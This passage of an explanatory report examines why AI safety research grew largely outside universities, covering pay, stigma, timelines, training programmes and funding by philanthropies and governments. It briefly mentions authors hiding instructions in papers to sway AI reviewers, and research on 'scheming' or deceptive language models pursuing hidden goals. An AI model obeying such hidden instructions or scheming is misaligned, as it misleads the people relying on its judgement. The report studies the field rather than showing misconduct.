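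Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science PhD student is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. FLI's fellowships pay $40,000 a year and MIT pays $52,764, so the OpenAI salary would be between $200,000 and $264,000. This range excludes shares, which make up a large part of pay at AI companies. On MIT's stipend, a student gives up about $1.2 million in salary over a doctorate of typical length.

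But few people could get a job at OpenAI instead of starting a doctorate. The choice is more realistic after the doctorate, when a new PhD can take a postdoc or go to a company. The University of Alabama at Birmingham tells professors to budget $71,233 for a postdoc, and OpenAI would pay about three or four times as much. After the postdoc, the researcher still has to compete for a professorship.

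Pay explains much of the general movement into industry, but less of the choices made by people who care most about safety. Five of CHAI's students went to non-profits, which can rarely match company salaries. According to Transformer, DeepMind in the early 2010s also gave people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, said he was relatively well insulated from OpenAI's commercial work. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post, lists access to the best models and money that researchers can spend flexibly among the attractions of working at a company.

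Around 2022, companies began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Researchers choosing an employer in 2026 therefore have a stronger reason to prefer a university than they did in 2017, though companies pay more.

### From fringe to fashionable

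In the field's early years, many academics were suspicious of the people in it as well as their ideas. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared it to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Such suspicion could damage a young researcher's career, which depends on the good opinion of senior colleagues.

Surveys suggest that opinion was never as uniform as this implies. The AI Impacts project has several times surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. About half of those who answered in 2016, and about 70% in 2022 and 2023, thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did. Most people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

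Both accounts can be true. A professor could want more work on reliable software and still think talk of superintelligence was silly. Opinion of AI safety in general was fairly favourable from the start, and the stigma applied mainly to the long-term arguments that had motivated the field's donors.

CHAI's record seems to count against the view that stigma drove people out. Its students became professors between 2017 and 2021, when the subject was less respectable, and none have since, although the leading conferences accepted 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020. Stigma may still have affected which students succeeded. Sadigh and Fisac both worked on how robots can interact safely with people, and Hadfield-Menell's assistance games also came out of robotics, so a hiring committee could judge all three as roboticists, regardless of its view of Bostrom's arguments about AI risk.

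The stigma probably did more to keep people from entering universities than to make them leave. Someone who took the arguments about long-term AI risk seriously in 2012 would have had trouble finding a supervisor who agreed, and could read about and discuss the subject online without one. By the time computer science departments became welcoming, the field already had employers outside universities and its own ways of working.

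Universities are hiring now. Saphra became an assistant professor at Boston University in July 2026, according to *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (John, 2026).

### Too slow for the problem

Many safety researchers expect AI to match or surpass people within a few years, which makes them impatient with slow work. Hilton described the attitude of someone who expects that to happen in two years: "We can't be standing around writing." Commenters were similarly impatient in their replies to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that the subject should become a respected academic field. One thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but "we need it in 10".

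Anyone confident that powerful AI will arrive within ten years has little reason to plan for tenure. A doctorate takes nearly six years, and the tenure decision takes about another six. Someone who starts a doctorate at 22 and goes straight into a tenure-track job won't have a secure post until 34, and most people take longer because they spend time as a postdoc in between.

The argument is much weaker for research, because PhD students make discoveries before they graduate. Hadfield-Menell started his doctorate in 2013 and published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016 and *The Off-Switch Game* in 2017, three years before he finished. A student who expects only five more years of useful work can spend them in a university lab, with a supervisor and the freedom to choose a subject, without ever applying for a professorship.

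Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon can also be wrong. A student who began a doctorate in 2016 would typically have finished in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared and demand for safety researchers started to grow quickly. Skipping the doctorate would have brought that person into the field sooner, but with less training for the years when it mattered more. Researchers disagree about whether someone starting in 2026 will have as much time.

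Peer review also frustrates researchers. Reviewing technical papers is hard, unpaid and compulsory for many researchers, and some give the job to a chatbot. The ICML conference has condemned this and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favorable reviews from AI. Even a good review comes months after the work is finished.

Professors have largely avoided the delays of peer review by posting papers online before they submit them. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. Academics still submit their papers because promotion depends on it, while someone at a non-profit or company may stop after posting online.

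### A career without a university

By the 2020s a person could enter the field, learn to do research and find a job without enrolling at a university. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) matches newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months. Owain Evans, the FLI grantee, supervises people through it and a similar fellowship, Astra, which offers funding and an office in Berkeley. Participants often post their results on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They may then join non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research or METR.

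This system has advantages. It is open to people whom a university could not easily employ. Chris Olah, whose work at OpenAI and then Anthropic did much to establish the study of neural networks' internal workings, has no university degree. Researchers can respond to a new model within weeks, and those at non-profits don't have to teach, as professors do, or deal with a company's communications department. The forums also host long, detailed and good-natured technical discussions, which conference reviewers seldom have time for.

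Its defenders think academia is slow and its incentives are wrong for the problem. One reader of *The role of academia in AI Safety* complained that a student who needs publications will choose a question that today's models can answer in a few months and avoid uncertain work on the central difficulties. Another thought that progress in a field without agreed methods usually comes from one person or a small, close group, so spreading simplified problems among many academics would achieve little.

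The post's author replied that breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail, and that writing papers forces them to be concrete. On this view, academia could supply both mentors and machine learning expertise. The author also pointed out that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for showing which input features led a model to its answer. The critics were thinking of a narrower kind of interpretability, reverse-engineering a network's internal calculations, and companies had led that work.

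One reader suggested that people outside universities could define the problems of alignment and leave academics to solve them. The model was computer vision, where ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave researchers a common test. In 2012 a Toronto team's program, AlexNet, did so well on it that much of the field switched to deep learning. But nobody has found a test that measures alignment as well as ImageNet measured object recognition, and a poor test would attract a lot of clever work on the wrong problem.

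Universities and the alternative system share many people. Evans has a doctorate from MIT, Bowman still holds his NYU post, and Filan went from CHAI to manage research at MATS. Universities have trained many of the non-profits' senior staff, so the non-profits depend on universities more than their independence suggests.

### Krueger's criticism

David Krueger, who has worked both inside and outside universities, thinks that safety researchers outside them should publish more in the usual academic venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post quoted by Transformer, he gave the three reasons he usually heard for not doing so: the researchers already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

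The first reason is the weakest, because a person who shows work only to colleagues cannot know who else might have improved it. The second is a real obstacle for someone without academic training, but a co-author from a university could remove it. The third is more understandable, because preparing a paper for a conference takes weeks that a small non-profit could spend on new research.

But ignorance of earlier work wastes time too. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability did not engage with their conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. A researcher who spends three months rediscovering a technique loses about as much time as a fast conference takes to publish a paper. Academic reviewers miss some repetition, but pointing to earlier work is one of the things they do most reliably.

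A small community can also agree too readily about what matters. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for reverse-engineering networks "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers linked to them. Other researchers, also quoted by Transformer, compared studies of "scheming" AI systems, which pursue hidden goals, to the ape language experiments of about 50 years ago. Some scientists then believed they had taught apes to use language, but critics later argued they had read too much into the animals' signs. Most papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The researchers who made the comparison took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

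The forums are another barrier. To become a member of the AI Alignment Forum, even a professional alignment researcher must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. An established professor has little reason to do this. Krueger wrote that some of the confident claims made on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", make such professors think its users know just enough to be sure of themselves. The field's own habits therefore contribute to the stigma described earlier.

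Insularity also limits political influence. Most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest, according to a Pew survey cited by Transformer, and that trust rests partly on training, credentials and outside review. As a Berkeley professor who had co-written a standard textbook, Russell could get a hearing from senators and European negotiators that an anonymous forum user with an equally good argument could not.

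Some of these criticisms have reasonable answers. Academic fields have their own cliques, and bad reviewers do not improve a paper. People who know one another can also start a project with a single message. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said that a stranger's application creates work because he has to vet the person from scratch. This speed and trust were valuable when almost nobody worked on alignment, but relying on them is a worse way to choose people now that thousands want to join.

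Researchers who work outside universities can still meet academic standards. Researchers at FAR.AI and CHAI developed the attack on the Go program KataGo and presented it at ICML. As a non-profit, FAR.AI could move quickly and employ engineers, and the paper still went through ordinary review. Transformer's criticism of the field is also a hopeful sign, because the foundation that is its main funder supports much of the system it criticises.

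### Scholars who stayed, and students who want to come

Some academics have chosen on principle not to work at AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026), who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, describe how friends and colleagues had left those universities. They fear that expertise is gathering in what they call the "Silicon Tower", leaving society less able to govern what the companies build.

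Chandar, an economist, and Frazier, a legal scholar, acknowledge what they are giving up. They note that OpenAI's median researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour, using models months ahead of those the public can buy. If that advantage lasts, a technical researcher who stays in a university will fall behind in output as well as pay. Chandar and Frazier's independence is part of what makes their work on AI companies useful, but a researcher who needs to experiment on the newest models gives up more by staying outside those companies.

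People also leave companies. Alex Turner, a former research fellow at CHAI, joined Google DeepMind to work on alignment and later resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), he explains that he had fought the company's AI contract with the Pentagon from the inside and lost. A tenured professor can oppose a university's decisions and keep the job.

Universities could easily fill places for new safety researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Most rejected applicants still want to work on safety, and many would make good PhD students.

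Students need supervisors, though. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had drawn some natural language processing academics into interpretability. Ahmed worries that as experienced researchers leave for industry, fewer remain to train the next generation. A professor on leave at Anthropic or Google can still mentor a few people through MATS, but someone else at the university has to supervise the students who would have joined the professor's lab.

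## Was money the limit, and where did funders send it?

Professors need money to pay the safety students they supervise, and Open Philanthropy was the most likely private donor for most of the past decade. It had given about $336 million for AI safety by the end of 2024, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database. The next-largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given about $53 million.

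### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Technical groups and PhD students at universities received about $50 million of the $336 million. This is the sum of Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, to professors at Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal, and to its 40 AI fellows, plus about $15 million for work on deep learning in 2022. It averages $5.6 million a year over the nine years from 2016 to 2024, enough for about 55 American PhD students at a time.

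| Recipients, to the end of 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical groups and PhD students at universities | about $50 million | 15% |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 9% |
| Everyone else, mainly non-profits | about $256 million | 76% |

This division is rough. It assigns each grant to the organisation that received it and misses smaller awards to individual professors. It treats the whole 2022 round as university money, although a few recipients worked elsewhere. It leaves out Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because most of the institute's work was not technical.

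The biggest uncertainty is whether the $336 million includes the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in 2019 to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It probably does, which would roughly double the universities' share. But the centre advises governments on policy, so the money did little for technical safety research.

Some money also reached academics through other organisations. BERI spent about $3 million of Open Philanthropy's money helping CHAI, and Open Philanthropy gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million to pass on to researchers. The non-profit FAR.AI received $12 million to distribute to academics and independent researchers, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Counting all of this as university money would raise universities' share from 15% to about 21%.

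In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then still a non-profit, $30 million over three years, more than it gave CHAI in a decade. It mainly wanted influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Even at today's prices, the same sum would have paid for more than 50 complete American doctorates. In a 2026 discussion of the funder's hiring, one reader called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong.

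Non-profits received most of the rest. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million to the research group Epoch AI, about as much as FLI had divided among 37 teams in 2015. It also gave $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which a former CHAI student runs. Most of its AI safety money went to a few large grants to organisations, of a size that a professor with a handful of students seldom needs. These raised the average grant to $1.67 million, although half of its AI safety grants were for $257,000 or less.

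### The charge of bias

In early 2023 a researcher who had been advising Open Philanthropy complained that it had failed to fund several academics who were obvious choices. The researcher blamed an anti-academic bias, and said the staff knew of this opinion and disagreed with it.

The grantmaker responsible replied that nobody had decided to turn these people down. The critic had sent a list of professors in November and December 2022, and the grantmaker had not yet contacted them. The grantmaker conceded that Open Philanthropy should have contacted at least a few of them by February, and predicted that most of the critic's suggestions would prove good.

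The grantmaker also acknowledged disagreeing more generally with the critic about how well academic culture leads people to the truth and how much academic research had contributed to alignment. The grantmaker conceded part of the charge by adding that these doubts had probably made contacting the professors a lower priority. When one person has far more work than time, a mild preference can decide which professors get funded, even if nobody ever rejects one.

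But other evidence suggests that funders did not simply dislike academics. The grantmaker had started work in November 2022, the month Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt. FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year, including $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. After the bankruptcy, many recipients of later grants had to return the money. The grantmaker spent the first few months on applications from people affected by the collapse, most of them professors. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start a new organisation than for funding the same person to do a doctorate or postdoc, because new organisations had often run into complications.

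A lack of staff probably hurt academics more than any bias against them. In 2023 this grantmaker was still the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was to fund technical safety research, and had no team. An open call would have brought in more proposals than one person could read, so the grantmaker delayed one and relied largely on suggestions from existing advisers. Even a professor with a very good proposal had little chance of being considered if those advisers did not know them.

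Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second technical team, agreed that Open Philanthropy had made too few grants because it had trouble hiring people to assess them. But Favaloro added that when the staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is the best direct evidence that good proposals were scarce. However, staff who ask their own contacts what they have missed may not hear about a computer vision professor who would move into safety if offered funding for two students.

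A campaigner who had run an AI policy advocacy group made nearly the opposite complaint, that AI safety funders spent too much on academic-style research and too little on political campaigning. The complaint was about AI policy, and much of the research took place outside universities. The campaigner also pointed out that the main funders did not score policy proposals against written criteria the way many ordinary foundations do. Published scores would make it much easier to test a charge of bias against academics.

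### A billion dollars and too few people to spend it

Spending by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, then grew quickly. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. That was more than the $336 million that the overview counted for the whole period to the end of 2024, though the overview used a narrower definition. Coefficient Giving's totals cover whole programmes, so they do not show how much went to universities.

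A shortage of staff still limited Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. In spring 2026 one of its senior grantmakers wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few had applied.

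The writer Scott Alexander doubted that spending the money could be so hard. He named five non-profits that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who study the field for a month or two and then give away millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, a much larger funder could do the same, and if it doesn't, the smaller fund should stop.

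The reply was that good organisations can be short of money for several reasons. Some want to depend less on one donor, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting for staff to review their requests. Coefficient Giving also expected its new recruits to spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and people to start projects that would fill them, which takes longer than choosing among applications.

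According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving closed its open call on AI governance in January 2026 to give its staff more time to look for gaps themselves. It expected to hold more calls on the subject but had not decided when. Relying on staff to find gaps probably puts universities at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving can persuade a talented person to leave a job and found a non-profit, but it cannot create a professorship without a university's agreement, and the university will take months to make the appointment.

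Academic grants are also at a disadvantage because they are typically small. In December 2025 two Canadian professors, Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton, won $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). That is four times what FLI's typical project received per year, but Coefficient Giving would have to make about 2,400 such grants to commit $1 billion. It made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for grant applicants. A $10 million grant to a non-profit probably takes longer to assess than a professor's application, but not 24 times as long. An overworked grantmaker with no view about universities would therefore still tend to favour large organisations.

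Other donors have also become much richer. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The funders it lists expected to give about $1.8 billion in total, though money passed between them is sometimes counted twice. Only $20 million, or about 1%, comes from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation on the list that concentrates on academic research. The others fund academics too, so the universities' true share is far higher.

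Coefficient Giving argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that total spending on the field is too low. It says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with its main donor's money. The field could still have too few staff, because even if Coefficient Giving has money to spare, a non-profit that wants to be independent of it needs other donors. But Coefficient Giving is trying to attract those donors, so it has a reason to describe the opportunities favourably.

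### Why governments did not take over

The founders expected philanthropists to start the field and governments to sustain it. But the NSF did not open its first programme devoted to safe machine learning until 27 February 2023, eight years after FLI's first call. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) names two private partners, Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was to provide a quarter of the $20 million planned over two years.

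The first round of awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, all led by universities, according to the NSF. That is about $1 million each, more than five times the average FLI grant in 2015. Most of the projects concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for keeping a learning system within safe limits. Princeton, for example, planned a supervisor that would watch a home robot or self-driving car and intervene when necessary. Only two of the 11 summaries mention systems that generate text or other content. One of these projects, at Harvard, sought mathematical guarantees that such systems would behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and Illinois, aimed to test and enforce limits on what such systems produce.

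The programme was small by the NSF's standards. The agency spent more than $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come*. The first safety awards equalled about 1.4% of that. The programme was also short-lived. The call had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and the NSF has since archived it.

Part of the explanation is that the NSF had little new money. Joel Widder, who has spent much of his career making the case for the agency, describes twenty years of growing duties and flat budgets in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026). When a budget is flat, a new subject has to take money from older ones, whose professors often sit on the panels that judge proposals. FLI's preference for projects the NSF was unlikely to fund did not help either.

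Governments have paid for a good deal of safety research without labelling it as such. Probably 400 to 800 students led universities' safety papers in 2025, and supporting that many at American prices would cost $40 million to $80 million a year. The real cost is lower because many of them study in cheaper countries, but still far more than the $5.6 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave university technical groups up to 2024. Much of the difference probably came from ordinary research grants, teaching posts and public fellowships. The NSF's graduate fellowships, for instance, support about 2,000 new students a year in all sciences. Britain set aside £117 million in 2022 for centres that would train at least 500 PhD students in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" among their priority areas.

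This kind of support works well when a subject is fashionable. A student with a public fellowship can work on chatbot safety in 2025 without applying to a safety funder, provided a supervisor is willing. But the same student can move to another subject the following year, and the fellowship doesn't commit the university to keeping a safety group. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* roughly estimated that academic money from outside the usual philanthropists normally contributed about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The growth in conference papers since then suggests that the true figure is now much nearer the top of that range.

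### American universities lose favour

American universities' public funding became less secure in 2026. In May, Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that the NSF appeared to be limiting funds to certain universities, for unclear reasons. In July, the White House announced an overhaul that would move billions of dollars from universities to AI and individual scientists (Chow, 2026, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*). Its stated aim was to restore America's scientific lead over China.

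The NSF set out its own version on 10 September in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). The agency's acting head promised fewer and simpler funding programmes, more use of AI to speed up discovery, and investment in outstanding students and early-career researchers. The statement describes frontier research as happening in "laboratories of every kind". By October the administration had told public research agencies to focus on national priorities, often bypassing universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Will US’ shift away from university-based research catch on?* (2026). A former head of a British research council warned that the idea might spread to the UK.

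Safety researchers, many of whom are young, could gain from some of this. A student with an individual award can join a professor who has no safety grant, as FLI's fellows can. Non-profits such as FAR.AI might also become eligible for more public money. But using AI to make discoveries is a different goal from making AI safe, and a university department that loses its general grants will have less money to try a new subject. Quinn (2026), in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, reports that the administration had already cut or frozen billions of dollars of research funding and cancelled grants on ideological grounds. A professor will hesitate to promise a student five years of support from an agency that might withdraw the money.

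Congress may limit the damage. Widder found that the NSF had lost its standing with the White House over the past twenty years, but that the congressional committees that set its budget had kept defending it.

In June 2026 the British government put £60 million into AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London, according to *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026). This money is for AI in general. The main public funder of safety research is the UK AI Security Institute, whose grants provide some of the best evidence on how many researchers want to do this work.

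### Were good proposals waiting?

If a lack of money was holding academics back, an open call should attract many good proposals that nobody else had funded. Several funders have held open calls since 2022. A dash in the table marks an unknown figure.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Money | University share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, deep learning (2022) | – | 24 named recipients | $14.5 million | 19 of the 24 |
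| NSF, first safety round (2023) | – | 11 | $10.9 million | all |
| AI Security Institute, systemic safety | more than 300 | 20 | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences (2025) | – | 27 | $10 million | probably most |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety (2025) | – | – | about $40 million planned | – |
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | up to £27 million | – |

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant round suggests that capable academics were available for safety research before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse, who were already interested in safety, but also well-known researchers established in other areas, such as Dan Klein at Berkeley, who works on language, and David Blei, a statistician at Columbia. The projects included work on making models truthful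 and improving the human feedback used in training. The average award was about $600,000. At least one recipient, David Bau at Northeastern, who studies the internal workings of language models, soon received another $562,128 over two years.

This was an effective way to bring professors into the field, but Open Philanthropy did not hold another broad call for technical safety research until 2025. A call in late 2023 covered only ways of testing AI agents. Between the two broad calls, ChatGPT came out, interest in safety grew rapidly, and a single grantmaker handled most of the technical proposals.

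For the 2025 call, Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million in five months and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical team made more than $150 million in grants over the whole year. This total shows that a team with more staff could find far more to fund than one person had, but it includes renewals and projects that the staff sought out themselves, so it doesn't show how many good applications the call produced.

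The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Two of the three projects it describes at length are at universities. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The third belongs to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit.

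The institute funded one in 13 proposals, but the 740 it rejected were not necessarily all good. It judged that only about one in eight proposals deserved a full application, and it funded 59% of those. If the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out were all worth funding, and cost as much as the winners, the institute would have needed about £18 million more to fund them all. That is a real shortage, but a modest one beside the billion dollars that Coefficient Giving was trying to spend in the same year. However, funders often choose the length of a shortlist to suit their budget, so some good proposals may have been rejected at the first stage.

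The AI Security Institute's earlier programme on systemic safety, which deals with AI's effects on society and its infrastructure, points to a larger shortage. Universities, businesses and non-profits could all apply. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82, and the institute funded 20 of those, about a quarter.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, an average of $370,000. Its call for 2026 offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, three of the university's professors shared $500,000 from the foundation for AI safety research, while another received $92,364 to study how to keep language models safe while they are in use.

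AI companies have also started paying for outside research. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to academics, students and others, and an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of the same size. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Caltech and Morgan State University among that fund's recipients, alongside non-profits and companies. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Mia Glaese of OpenAI says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs independent teams to test different approaches. A government body chooses who gets the Alignment Project's grants, which gives academics some protection from a donor whose products they may want to criticise.

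### Short of money or short of people?

If money was the main limit, funders would have rejected proposals they considered good and had nothing left over. That reasonably describes 2015, when FLI's applicants asked for about $100 million and received $7 million. It also fits CHAI, which raised less than a third of the annual budget Stuart Russell had in mind.

If the main limit was a shortage of people who could use the money, donors should have struggled to spend it even when they advertised, and there are signs that they did from 2018 onwards. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute left a large part of its biggest gift unspent because it could not hire, and Favaloro's colleagues found few excellent projects ready to start. But Open Philanthropy's fellowship had almost 400 applicants in 2021 and accepted four, so a shortage of willing students cannot explain the difficulty.

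Since 2022, donors have had unspent money while hundreds of teams applied for grants. A shortage of grantmakers explains this better than either earlier explanation. It also explains why FAR.AI, which had $12 million to give away, would consider only researchers whom a trusted expert had nominated. FAR.AI said it lacked the capacity to evaluate anyone else. This kind of shortage hurts academics more than most applicants, because they are numerous, ask for modest sums and often know nobody at the funder.

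An early shortage of money can also cause a later shortage of people. Some of the students whom nobody funded in 2017 would be supervisors today. If Open Philanthropy had instead spent the $30 million it gave OpenAI on 50 doctorates, and those students had become professors at the same rate as CHAI's (three in 16), about nine of them would now be running university groups.
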